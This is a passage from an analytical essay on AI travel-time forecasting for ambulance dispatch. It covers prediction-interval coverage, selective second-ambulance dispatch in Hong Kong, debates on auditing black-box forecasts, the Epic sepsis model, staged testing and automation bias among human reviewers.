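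The Skåne results don't show how the intervals would perform after either kind of change. The researchers repeated their evaluation on twenty random splits of the records, and coverage averaged just under 90%, which suggests the intervals were calculated correctly. However, random splitting puts trips from the same weeks in both the calibration and test sets, so the test trips resemble the calibration trips. A control room always has to forecast later trips from earlier ones, so calibrating on 2020 and testing on 2021 would have been closer to its task.

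Other fields have put prediction intervals through harder tests. *SteelAgent* (2026) tested 90% intervals for the strength of steel on data left out of training and calibration. Coverage ranged from 91.0% down to 37.6%, with the lowest figure when the researchers left out an entire data source. The average width of the intervals stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals across all the tests, so an engineer could not have told from the width that an interval had become unreliable. Nobody should expect the same figures for ambulances, but a service that takes over a neighbouring district could face the same problem.

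An interval can also adjust as outcomes arrive. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tested several methods on data with an abrupt shift. Standard conformal intervals with a 90% target fell to about 84% coverage because their margins came from errors before the shift. Adaptive conformal inference stayed close to 90%. It widens the next interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, by adjusting α, the miss rate used to set the interval. For a 90% target, the correction to α is nine times as large after a miss as after a success, so the corrections balance when one trip in ten falls outside its interval.

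For an ambulance service, the interval improves only after some ambulances have arrived late, so the first patients in a flood get no benefit. The control room can still count how often travel times fall outside their intervals. Out of 100 recent trips with 90% intervals, about ten should fall outside, and twenty would be a strong sign that something has changed. *SteelAgent* also recommends such a running check, though its results don't establish how often the check would raise a false alarm.

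### Long trips and rare routes

Coverage can be poor for some patients even when nothing has changed. Abid and colleagues show this with a deliberately crude range, the average of all training trips plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which would contain 95% of trips if the data were bell-shaped. The range was the same for every patient, about 3 to 72 minutes judging by the averages they report. It contained 96.5% of all trips, but only 69.9% of those on routes with 6 to 20 trips in the records and 44.2% of those on routes with five or fewer.

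The crude range ignores where the ambulance is going, so it isn't a forecast, and its misses don't show that a forecast for a rare route fails more than half the time. Trips on the rarest routes averaged about 96 minutes, so many would have fallen outside a range that ends at 72 minutes, however predictable they were. The example does show that a small group has little effect on overall coverage. Only 105 of the 20,738 trips were on the rarest routes, so if the range had missed all of them, overall coverage would have fallen by only about another 0.2 percentage points.

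With real forecast intervals, the fixed margin of 8.8 minutes was wider than necessary for short trips and too narrow for long ones. For the longest quarter of trips, coverage dropped to about 83%, so roughly one trip in six fell outside its interval instead of the intended one in ten. Using a separate margin for each priority level didn't solve the problem, because trips with the same priority can differ greatly in length.

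*Conformalized quantile regression* did better. It trains one model to predict a time that only 5% of similar trips would beat, and another to predict a time that 95% would beat. The two predictions are further apart for trips whose times vary more. It then uses the held-back trips to work out how far to move both limits to reach 90% coverage. Coverage stayed between 88.9% and 91.6% in all four quarters of the trips by distance. The intervals were wider, averaging 20.8 minutes, but most of the extra width should go to trips whose times are harder to predict.

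A separate fixed margin for each band of distance would be simpler, and the conformal guarantee would then apply within each band. The control room knows the distance when the call comes in, so it could pick the matching margin. Abid and colleagues don't report trying this.

No such fix works for very small groups. Holding back 15% of the 105 trips on the rarest routes provides about sixteen trips to set the margin. A 90% margin would then be the largest of the sixteen errors, so one badly recorded trip could determine it. A single street will usually have fewer than the nine held-back trips that a 90% guarantee requires. Abid and colleagues do not report conformal coverage for the rare routes, where it would be most useful.

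A good average can hide poor service to identifiable places. When misses fall mainly on long trips rather than at random, residents of outlying villages repeatedly face a higher risk of a misleading forecast than others in the region, and the service can find out in advance which villages are affected. Publishing only the overall coverage is then an ethical problem, because the service gives those residents a figure that it could know is false for them.

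The overall figure may also mislead about emergencies, because 70% of the Skåne trips were routine. Coverage ranged from about 86% to 92% across priority levels, a smaller gap than the one for distance. Still, a service that wants to know how well its intervals work in emergencies has to measure their coverage separately.

Patients would not get equal service even if the forecast intervals contained the actual travel time equally often everywhere. Those at the end of a long road would still wait longer, and an ambulance service could reach 90% coverage everywhere by giving remote places very wide intervals. A well-calibrated interval helps these patients only if the control room acts on the uncertainty, such as by sending another ambulance.

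### When to send a second ambulance

Sending two ambulances to every serious call would protect against a bad forecast but leave fewer for the next caller. Lin and colleagues therefore propose sending a second ambulance only when another route could plausibly be much faster.

Overlapping forecast intervals are a poor guide to which ambulance will arrive first. Suppose ambulance A will take 10 to 16 minutes and ambulance B 11 to 17, and all of the variation comes from the last road, which they share. The ranges overlap almost completely, but A always arrives a minute earlier. If the variation comes from separate roads, B will often arrive first. The control room therefore needs to know which roads slow down together.

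The researchers' method, IDEAL, starts from the route that Google predicts to be fastest. It then calculates how much sooner another ambulance could arrive:

δ = max over c in C of [c(z₁) − min over z of c(z)]

c is one possible set of travel times for all the roads, and C contains every set that is plausible under the model. The first ambulance's route is z₁, and z can be any route from either depot. The expression in brackets is the first ambulance's delay compared with the best route in that traffic. The software searches for the traffic that makes this delay largest. If δ exceeds a threshold, the control room sends a second ambulance along the best route for that traffic.

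In one possible state of the traffic in the Mid-Levels case, the trip takes 932 seconds from Morrison Hill and 792 from Mount Davis, a gap of 140 seconds. If that were the largest plausible gap, the control room would send both ambulances under a one-minute threshold but only one under a three-minute threshold, in which case the patient would wait the extra 140 seconds.

The method estimates plausible travel times from records of 1,781 cardiac arrests in the area between 2014 and 2023. The records don't include the route or the exact driving time, so the researchers estimate the driving time by subtracting the crew's usual preparation time and 1.9 seconds per floor from the interval between the call and the first CPR. Training is based on the assumption that the crew took the fastest route according to the software's current estimates for individual roads. The software compares the total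 time for that route with the estimated driving time and adjusts the road estimates.

The method describes each road by a list of numbers based on features such as its length and number of lanes, as well as the weather and the time. Roads with similar lists slow down together in the scenarios. How much they can slow depends on how far the model underestimated travel times for past trips in similar conditions.

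Unlike a conformal interval, this set of scenarios has no stated coverage. The researchers fit its size by minimising the average absolute error, which steers the result towards the median, so in principle up to about half of past trips would have needed a larger set to account for their delay. The method therefore counts a fairly narrow range of scenarios as "plausible" and may miss some cases in which a second ambulance would have helped.

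The threshold reflects how much a second ambulance costs the rest of the service:

threshold = burden of sending a second ambulance ÷ added risk to the patient per second of delay

This formula makes it harder to justify a second ambulance for distant patients. On the Amsterdam survival curve, a minute's delay lowers the chance of survival for a cardiac-arrest patient without CPR by about 4.4 percentage points at five minutes, but only about 0.75 at twelve. If a possible saving of 30 seconds justifies a second ambulance for the patient five minutes away, the patient twelve minutes away would need a possible saving of nearly three minutes. In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues tried a range of thresholds to see how many extra ambulances each would require, rather than using this formula to set one.

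### The 1,160 replays

The experiment used live traffic estimates to replay 1,160 calls from places in northwestern Hong Kong Island where cardiac arrests had occurred. For each call, the researchers simulated Google's route from each depot and the second route that IDEAL proposed, then counted the fastest of the three trips as the best available option.

Dispatching by fixed districts selected the best option in 49.7% of cases, and dispatching by Google's forecast did so in 84.1%. Sending one ambulance from each depot on Google's routes raised this to 88.4%. Always sending two ambulances, one on Google's first choice and one on IDEAL's route, raised it to 95.8%. The table gives the regret in seconds.

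| What the control room sends | Mean regret | Mean regret in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One ambulance, by fixed district | 59.6 | 324.1 |
| One ambulance, by Google's forecast | 5.2 | 79.8 |
| Two ambulances, on Google's routes | 3.4 | 60.9 |
| IDEAL, second ambulance for 25% of calls | 3.7 | 61.6 |
| IDEAL, second ambulance for 50% of calls | 2.5 | 43.3 |
| IDEAL, second ambulance for every call | 1.0 | 20.5 |

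Most of the average time saved comes from using a forecast at all. Replacing fixed districts with Google's forecast saves about 54 seconds per call, and always adding IDEAL's second ambulance saves about 4 more. The average is a poor summary of the second gain, because most patients lose nothing from a wrong forecast while a few lose a minute or more. With Google's forecast alone, the worst 5% of cases (58 calls) account for about three-quarters of the total regret, or time lost to wrong forecasts.

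The fall from 60.9 to 20.5 seconds in the worst cases is the paper's most striking result, but it requires sending two ambulances to every call. The selective rule is arguably more useful because it sends a second ambulance to only a quarter of calls and does about as well in the worst cases as Google's routes do with two ambulances every time.

A simpler selective rule based on Google's optimistic and pessimistic estimates did worse. It compares the worst traffic on one route with the best traffic on the other, even though both routes may slow down together. When it sent a second ambulance to half the calls, regret in the worst 5% was 62.8 seconds, compared with 43.3 for IDEAL.

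The benchmark favours IDEAL in the comparison between the two-ambulance policies. It contains only three routes, so sending ambulances on both of Google's routes can show regret only when IDEAL's own route is faster than both. The reported percentages imply that IDEAL's pair arrived earlier in 134 replays, later in 49 and at the same time in the other 977. IDEAL's pair therefore has a real advantage within the simulation, but a smaller one than "95.8% against 88.4%" might suggest.

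A more serious limitation is that no ambulance drove any of these routes. The simulator queries Google for a route, uses Google's predicted time for the next stretch of road as the true time, moves the ambulance to the end of that stretch and queries again. The "realised" travel time is the sum of these predictions. The experiment therefore measures how well Google's first forecast agrees with its later ones, and it cannot detect errors that Google makes consistently.

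The simulation also leaves out the effect of sirens. In Skåne, real emergency trips took 54% of the time Google estimated. If that ratio applied equally to both routes in Hong Kong, the Mid-Levels regret would shrink from 140 seconds to about 76. If a siren helped more on one route than on the other, the choice of depot could also change.

The results also depend on the setting. Lin and colleagues chose an area where either of the two depots could often be the faster choice, which is where fixed districts do worst. Each replay also assumes that both depots have an ambulance ready. Many of the city's addresses presumably have one depot that is clearly closest, and on a busy night that depot may have no ambulance left to send.

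The researchers repeated the experiment with 705 calls in Sha Tin, a different district, without retraining the model. Always sending two ambulances with IDEAL matched the best option in 98.2% of cases, compared with 73.9% for two ambulances on Google's routes. The method's success on unfamiliar roads is encouraging, but it is odd that it came closer to the best option there than in the area it was trained on. Much of the benefit may come from trying any sensible third route, whether or not the model has learned anything about uncertainty. The experiment didn't test this by including a comparison with an ordinary alternative route.

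A trial on real roads could answer some of these questions and would produce data that ordinary dispatch records lack. When the service sends two ambulances to the same patient, it can record how long each one took and learn whether its first choice was right. But the second ambulance would have to finish its trip even after the first had arrived, which would keep it from other patients for longer.

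## Whether a life-and-death decision may rest on a forecast no one can fully audit

Anyone can time the trip from the Morrison Hill depot and compare it with Google's forecast of 712 seconds, but nobody outside Google can check why it predicted that figure. Any ambulance service that buys traffic forecasts can likewise learn a good deal about how well they perform but very little about how the supplier produces them. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether knowing how well a forecast performs is enough when a life depends on the decision.

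### Four kinds of audit

Suppose the software sent ambulance A and the patient died, although ambulance B would have arrived sooner. An *audit* can mean inspecting the system's code and training data for mistakes, explaining why it forecast such a short travel time for A, testing its performance by comparing thousands of forecasts with actual arrival times, or reconstructing the event from the exact traffic speeds, map and software version used at that minute.

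The table assumes that the traffic feed is a trade secret and that its supplier changes it without notice.

| Kind of audit | What the service needs | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting code and data | Access to programs and training data | Only the service's own software |
| Explaining an output | The inputs and their effect on the result | How the feed's speeds affected the forecast, but not why the feed gave those speeds |
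| Testing performance | Forecasts and matching arrival times | A full test, valid for the version that ran at the time |
| Reconstructing an event | A stored copy of every input and output | Whatever the service saved that night |

Reconstruction is the easiest of these to lose. Google gives no estimates for past dates, a problem Abid and colleagues encountered in Skåne, so an investigator can't find out a year after a death what it would have predicted that night. The CAD software can easily prevent this by storing each forecast as it arrives, including those for ambulances that weren't sent.

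Suppliers can also change how a familiar number is calculated. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019). People who knew how far to trust the old index could not assume that the new one was equally reliable. An ambulance service could watch for such changes by requesting forecasts for the same few hundred trips at the same hour every week. If all the forecasts jumped on an ordinary day, that would suggest the supplier had changed something.

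Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, explains that knowing which algorithm a system follows (functional transparency) doesn't guarantee knowing how the code carries it out (structural transparency) or what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and data (run transparency). Textbooks describe the algorithms that find the shortest route, so a dispatcher's engineers may have full functional transparency. The code could still contain a bug, and the engineers couldn't learn from the textbook or the code that at 18:29 the feed showed a blocked road as clear. Run transparency matters most after a death, and a service can partly secure it for itself by saving its data.

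Creel also describes a way to find errors without reading all the code. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same calculation through two standard software packages. Differences between the results exposed coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. A control room could run two routing programs and investigate the trips on which they differ by several minutes.

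Even full access to a supplier's code might not be enough for an emergency service to understand its forecasts. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal, questions whether seeing inside a system is enough to understand or govern it. A service that inspected a supplier's neural network, for example, would find a very long list of numbers that might not explain its predictions.

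### Whether a good record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs helped. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Tested software that no one can explain could likewise be better than untested software whose workings are understood.

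The philosopher Alex John London defends this view for medical AI. He argues that people who would give up accuracy to get an explanation are asking patients to accept the additional errors. They may also overrate professional judgment. London notes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own predictions and undervalue statistical methods.

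Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the idea into a theory called computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe an algorithm's output if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability comes from comparing results with known solutions and real data, checking that the results hold when the model's assumptions change, looking at the history of similar systems, and asking experts. None of this requires anyone to follow the computation. They argue that explanations only move the problem, because the tool that explains an algorithm is usually another algorithm that nobody can fully follow.

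They conclude, more modestly than their title suggests, that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act on an algorithm's prediction. Two doctors may both accept a reliable prediction that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), yet one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms to avoid side effects. Similarly, a control room with a reliable travel-time forecast must still decide whether to prefer the ambulance most likely to arrive first or the one most likely to arrive within twelve minutes.

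Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling but still see reasons for fear. A common fear is that opacity hides bias. A dispatch service can address part of this fear without inspecting the model by comparing forecast errors across neighbourhoods, provided it has enough trips from each.

Durán has since made the theory more demanding. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) describes a neural network that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Durán still considers the system unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on law and society and nobody can read it from a face. So a high score has to come with evidence that the system was built competently, with sound concepts, and that other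 researchers have examined the results. A travel-time model could likewise score well because most of its test trips repeat the same few hospital transfers.

This stricter version makes a secret traffic feed harder to defend. Durán's evidence includes how developers collected and cleaned the data, why they chose their methods, how they treated errors and whether others could replicate the results. An ambulance service can learn almost none of this about a trade secret, so it has little evidence beyond its own tests. The case for believing Google's forecast would therefore be weaker than the case for believing an equally accurate published model.

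The dispute only partly covers dispatch. Creel excludes deliberate concealment from her analysis, and Durán and Jongsma concentrate on opacity that comes from complexity, but a company could explain much of its traffic feed and chooses not to for commercial reasons. A large customer can therefore bargain for notice of changes, a version number with each forecast, and test results, even if it never sees the code.

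Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against every tool that lacks an explanation. By that standard, software that shows a dispatcher a predicted time is easier to justify than software that assigns the ambulance itself. Published accounts of Hong Kong's system don't make clear which it does.

### What an interpretable model secures

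Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand from the start, rather than use black boxes with or without explanations added afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

Explanations added after a forecast is made have limits in dispatch. LIME, a method Creel describes, tests how a model's output changes around one case and fits a simple formula to the pattern. A control room could try this on a commercial route service by varying the origin, destination and departure time. It would learn how the forecast depends on those three inputs, but not which drivers' phones made a road look clear.

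Abid and colleagues used a related method, SHAP, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. With it, they confirmed that their model relies mostly on place and hardly on the time of day. This is useful to an engineer but would not warn a dispatcher about a closed bridge. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review, notes that SHAP and LIME don't by themselves establish causes. However, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding and the accuracy of doctors working with AI.

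Rudin's alternative seems to lose little accuracy in predicting travel times. In Skåne, the neural network was off by an average of 4.72 minutes and polynomial regression, a much simpler statistical formula, by 5.24. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did worse than either, at 5.79. The short decision tree of Norén and colleagues and NYU Tandon's EMVAID were also about as accurate as more complex models.

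Nobody has shown that dispatch must give up much accuracy to get a model that people can follow, although half a minute can change which of two ambulances ranks first, and a formula with a term for every district is hard to read. Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on models people can follow would defeat the purpose of AI. That is a fair question about medical scans, but it has less force for the Skåne model, which has only five inputs.

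In one medical example, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed care could have sent these patients home. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and correct it.

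A similar problem could arise in dispatch if the service always parks a spare ambulance in one district. The spare would make arrival times there look excellent, and a planner might conclude that the district no longer needed it. A readable model would show the suspiciously good figure, but someone would still have to know about the spare to interpret it.

London draws a different lesson from the pneumonia case. He argues that the model was correct for one question and people wanted to use it to answer another. A readable model can encourage this mistake. In New York, ambulances moved slightly faster on streets with unprotected bike lanes, and Namdarpour and colleagues planned to use their model to estimate the effect of adding or removing lanes. The curve for bike lanes is easy to read, but only testing such a change can show whether it would speed up ambulances.

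EMVAID also shows that an interpretable model doesn't make its input data transparent. The training software builds many small decision trees in turn. Each uses a single factor, such as traffic speed, to reduce the error left by the earlier trees, so the trees for one factor add up to that factor's curve. Some of the data behind the simulated traffic came from the company Airsage, and the curve can't show how Airsage produced that data.

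Suppose such a model ran on a live feed, and its curve for traffic speed added 6 mph to the ambulance's forecast speed when traffic moved at 20 mph and nothing when it moved at 10. The feed reports 20 mph on a road where a crash has just slowed cars to 10. The model then forecasts that the ambulance will travel at 18 mph instead of 12, so it predicts 3 minutes 20 seconds for a mile that takes 5 minutes. An engineer could trace the whole error to the traffic speed within minutes, but the control room would have had no warning from the model beforehand.

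Interpretability offers some protection here. Because engineers know how much the feed can change a forecast, they can limit the feed's influence when it disagrees with the speeds of the service's own vehicles, or switch to typical speeds for that hour. This matters for New York's plans because the people running the project hope to guide vehicles in real time, according to Smart Cities Dive.

EMVAID's typical error presumably measures how closely its predictions match the simulator that supplied its training data, so a planner who understands every curve still doesn't know how accurate the model would be on real streets.

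### What testing can prove

Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives correct results most of the time. He acknowledges the philosopher Paul Humphreys's objection that a system can meet this definition and still make rare but serious errors. Those errors matter most for an ambulance service, and testing for them takes surprisingly many calls.

Say that a serious error means sending an ambulance along a road that has been closed for hours, and that the service will tolerate fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n dispatches in a row without a serious error would be

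0.999ⁿ

If the true rate of serious errors were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in n independent dispatches would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. A service that completes about 3,000 dispatches without a serious error can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other limits, dividing 3 by the tolerated rate gives approximately the number of error-free dispatches needed.

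The 95% confidence figure means that a system that breaks the limit would pass the test no more than 5% of the time, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. One serious error during the test raises the number of dispatches required to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would have about a one in four chance of at least one serious error in the first 3,000 dispatches, and so of needing a longer test.

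The count applies separately to each group the service wants to make the claim about. This quickly becomes impractical, as the Skåne records show.

| Trips | Number in two years | Time to collect 2,995 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,738 | 3.5 months |
| Emergencies | 2,345 | 2.6 years |
| Rarest routes | 105 | 57 years |

Even a perfect record on all 105 trips along the rarest routes would only rule out error rates above about 2.8%. Residents along those routes can't have the same statistical assurance as people in the city, however much the service spends on analysis. The service could treat similar rural roads as one group, but it would then be relying on a judgment that they are similar.

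When the model changes, the count of dispatches may have to restart. Some changes obviously don't matter, such as a new map of another country. Engineers can judge whether the old results still apply only if the supplier announces what it changed. If it doesn't, the 3,000 dispatches may mix several versions. With a new version every month, Skåne would collect about 860 trips on each, enough to rule out only a rate above roughly 1 in 290. The most practical objection to a secret feed is that it shortens the time for which anyone can trust a test result, even though it doesn't prevent testing.

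The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that future calls resemble past ones. Three thousand dispatches in dry weather don't show how reliable the forecasts are during a flood. The service must also be able to recognise errors, which is difficult because choosing a slightly slower ambulance usually leaves no evidence, unlike sending one down a closed road.

Smaller errors, such as the delays of about a minute in the Hong Kong replays, are too common for this kind of test, because no system will get through 3,000 calls without one. A service has to measure how often they happen and compare that rate with those of the alternatives.

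### Why tested parts can fail together

Each supplier may be able to show that its own product works. Suppose a dispatch depends on five inputs: the ambulance's position, the patient's address, the map, the traffic speeds and the siren adjustment. If each is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right in

0.99⁵ = 95.1%

of cases. About one dispatch in twenty would use at least one wrong input, even though every supplier could truthfully advertise 99%.

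In practice, the errors will often share a cause. A mobile network failure could stop ambulances from reporting their positions and also cut off the traffic data from drivers' phones. Shared failures can make it more likely that all the inputs are right at once. If all five always failed together, they would all be right 99% of the time, compared with about 95% if they failed independently. But a backup that shares a cause of failure with the main system can stop working when the service needs it. Two independent traffic feeds that are each wrong 1% of the time are both wrong once in 10,000 cases. If both use data from the same phone company, they could both be wrong as often as once in 100.

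Correct parts can also produce a wrong result when combined. Creel mentions ready-made mathematical functions that still return a number when given a type of data the programmer didn't intend. A dispatch system could receive accurate speeds in kilometres per hour and read them as miles per hour, even though the feed and the model had each passed their own tests. Some wrong inputs do no harm because they leave the ranking of the ambulances unchanged. Only a test of the complete system, from the call to the arrival, measures how often patients wait longer.

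### The Epic sepsis model

The clearest case of an outside test overturning a supplier's figures comes from hospitals. Epic, an American company, included a model in its patient-records software that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis every fifteen minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, though Epic kept its details secret and had published little about its performance.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a test of the model on their own hospital's records. They compared its scores with actual cases of sepsis across 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

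Epic told customers that its model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the measure Durán quotes for the photograph classifier, but the Michigan researchers found a score of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them. It also raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, but only about 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors could spend much of their time checking false alarms.

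Epic disputed the findings and said that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model, including the data it used and how it defined the start of sepsis. Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first.

The sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics, so it was opaque mostly because it was kept secret. To show that it performed badly, Wong and colleagues needed patient records, a clear definition of sepsis and the freedom to publish, but not the formula. An ambulance service could test a traffic feed the same way by comparing stored forecasts with arrival times.

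The case also shows the limits of testing. The evidence came from one academic medical centre, after many hospitals had adopted the model, and it covered a version that Epic later replaced. Durán and Jongsma mention a cancer-care system, IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose reliability differed between a New York hospital and one in Copenhagen. A supplier's figures from one city can justify trying its forecast in another, but they don't justify skipping a local test.

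### How auditable the alternatives are

It would be unfair to require all this of software and nothing of the dispatcher it replaces. Nobody can inspect the experience that leads a dispatcher to prefer the coast road. Dispatchers can explain a choice, but people often come up with such reasons afterwards, and several reasons may fit the same choice. Recordings and logs help investigators reconstruct a call, but not what the dispatcher was thinking.

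Testing people is no easier. If twenty people work in a control room, 3,000 calls average 150 each. Someone who handles 150 calls without a serious error could still have a serious-error rate of up to about 2%. Services nevertheless let people dispatch ambulances because of their training, supervision and general record of competence. Durán and Jongsma cite a similar argument against requiring more transparency of medical AI than of doctors.

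A faulty software update can affect every call in the city as soon as it is installed, whereas dispatchers differ from one another and are unlikely to all develop the same new fault overnight. It is therefore reasonable to require more evidence for software than for any one dispatcher, but the reason is how many calls a failure could affect and has little to do with whether anyone can read the code.

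Fixed districts are the easiest to audit in most respects. Anyone can read the map, explain why an ambulance came from a certain depot and reconstruct the decision years later. But fixed districts still depend on a forecast, because whoever drew the boundaries assumed that each depot would usually be the quickest for its own district. In the Hong Kong replays, which covered an area poorly suited to fixed districts, that assumption failed about half the time. A service that kept fixed districts only because they are transparent would make some patients wait longer so that its decisions were easier to audit.

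### From past records to live dispatch

A service can defend relying on a forecast it can't inspect if it tests the complete system and puts patients at risk only after safer tests have gone well. It should write down beforehand what result would make it stop.

Testing should start with past records, because a mistake there harms nobody. The service should train the forecasting model on earlier trips, test it on later ones, and report results separately for emergencies, long trips and outlying areas. A commercial traffic feed can be tested this way only if somebody saved its old forecasts. Otherwise the service must start storing them and wait until it has enough to test.

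In the next stage, silent running, the software makes forecasts and choices on live calls, but dispatchers don't see them and continue as before. This tests the actual feed, including its delays and failures, and provides the stored inputs an investigator would need. It can't fully test the choices, because there is still no way to observe when an ambulance that wasn't sent would have arrived.

The service could answer that question with a controlled trial, using the forecast on randomly chosen shifts and its existing method on the others. Comparing individual calls would be misleading because sending an ambulance to one patient affects which ambulances are available for the next. Travel times in Skåne varied by about 7 minutes even for the same route and hour. With that much variation, detecting an average difference of 30 seconds would take roughly 3,100 calls in each group under standard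 assumptions, and more if calls on the same shift have similar delays.

Measuring deaths would take far longer than measuring arrival times. A trial would need about 14,700 patients in each group to detect a rise in survival after cardiac arrest from 10% to 11%. The part of Hong Kong that Lin and colleagues studied had 1,781 cardiac arrests in ten years, so a trial there would take more than 160 years. In a realistic trial, researchers would have to measure arrival times and infer the effect on survival from existing survival curves, which are uncertain.

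Some people will object to assigning patients to a method by chance. The objection is strong if one method is clearly better, but the earlier stages should have shown that. While nobody knows which is better, switching the whole city at once is also an experiment on patients, and the service will learn less from it.

If the trial goes well, monitoring continues for as long as the software is in use. Suppose the service counts serious errors in blocks of 3,000 dispatches and stops using the forecast at the eighth error in a block. A system that makes a serious error in 1 in 1,000 dispatches would average three per block and trigger a stop in about 1% of blocks. A system with three times that error rate would trigger a stop in about two-thirds of blocks. A lower threshold would catch more bad systems but cause more false alarms, so the choice of threshold depends on how good the fallback is.

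When the supplier announces a new version, the service can run it alongside the old one, without acting on its forecasts, before switching. An unannounced change affects patients before the service can test it, and monitoring can then only limit how many calls a fault reaches.

The service also needs another way to send ambulances after it stops using the forecast. Durán recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software errors. Poor testing missed the errors, and the machine had no separate safety mechanism to prevent the overdoses. For dispatch, fixed districts could be that mechanism if the service keeps the boundaries up to date and dispatchers practise using them while the forecast still works.

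## What a human dispatcher can catch

Control rooms can have a person review the software's choice before acting on it, and EENA wants that person to make the final decision. In the simulated Mid-Levels call, the dispatcher would have seen the same two travel times that the software ranks. A dispatcher who relies only on those times will always agree with the software, even when its choice adds 140 seconds to the response.

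### What an override has to beat

A dispatcher improves on the software only by refusing its wrong choices much more readily than its right ones. Suppose two ambulances are free and the software picks the slower one with probability p. The dispatcher overrules a share h of these wrong choices and a share f of the right ones. Each override of a wrong choice corrects an error and each override of a right choice creates one, so errors become rarer only if

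p × h > (1 − p) × f

In the Hong Kong replays, Google's forecast selected the best option 84.1% of the time. At that accuracy, a dispatcher's overrides help more often than they cause delays only if the dispatcher is more than 5.3 times as likely to overrule a wrong forecast as a right one. A dispatcher who overrules on a hunch is equally likely to overrule either, so about 16 of every 100 overrides would help the patient and 84 would cause a delay. If the software were right 98% of the time, the required ratio would rise to 49. Better software therefore makes useful oversight harder, and it also gives dispatchers fewer errors to learn from.

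The formula gives a five-second error the same weight as a five-minute one, so a dispatcher who catches only the worst errors, such as routing an ambulance over a closed bridge, can help even with a lower ratio.

Checking the software's choice also takes time. In the same replays, following Google's forecast delayed patients by an average of 5.2 seconds compared with the best option. If every ambulance waits ten seconds for approval, patients lose more time on average than a perfect dispatcher could save them. Real errors may be larger than the simulated ones, but it would still be safer to send the software's choice at once and let the dispatcher review it while the crew gets to the vehicle.

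The review is useful only if the dispatcher knows something the software doesn't. A crew may report a blocked street by radio, or a caller may mention that the police have closed the bridge. A second navigation app is less help if it gets its data from the same phones as the software. Abid and colleagues suggest that a wide prediction interval could prompt dispatchers to look for more information, so they wouldn't have to check every call. But the interval would give no warning on the first night that a bridge closes.

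Dispatchers also need the authority to reject a recommended route. If managers ask them to justify every override but never an accepted recommendation, accepting is safer for their careers. They need to practise choosing routes themselves and to find out how their past overrides turned out.

### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the dispatcher sends the recommended ambulance even though a crew has just reported that the route is blocked. In an error of omission, no warning appears on the screen, so the dispatcher overlooks a patient who is still waiting.

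*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found automation bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams. Training and instructions didn't prevent it. The review also covers complacency, in which people stop properly checking a machine that usually works. This happens when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do in a control room on a busy night. Telling staff to stay alert after a bad dispatch is therefore a remedy with a poor record.

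A more recent trial in Pakistan found a similar problem among doctors trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice.

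People may also lose skills they no longer use. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. In a control room, dispatchers hired after the forecast was introduced may also never have learned which roads flood.

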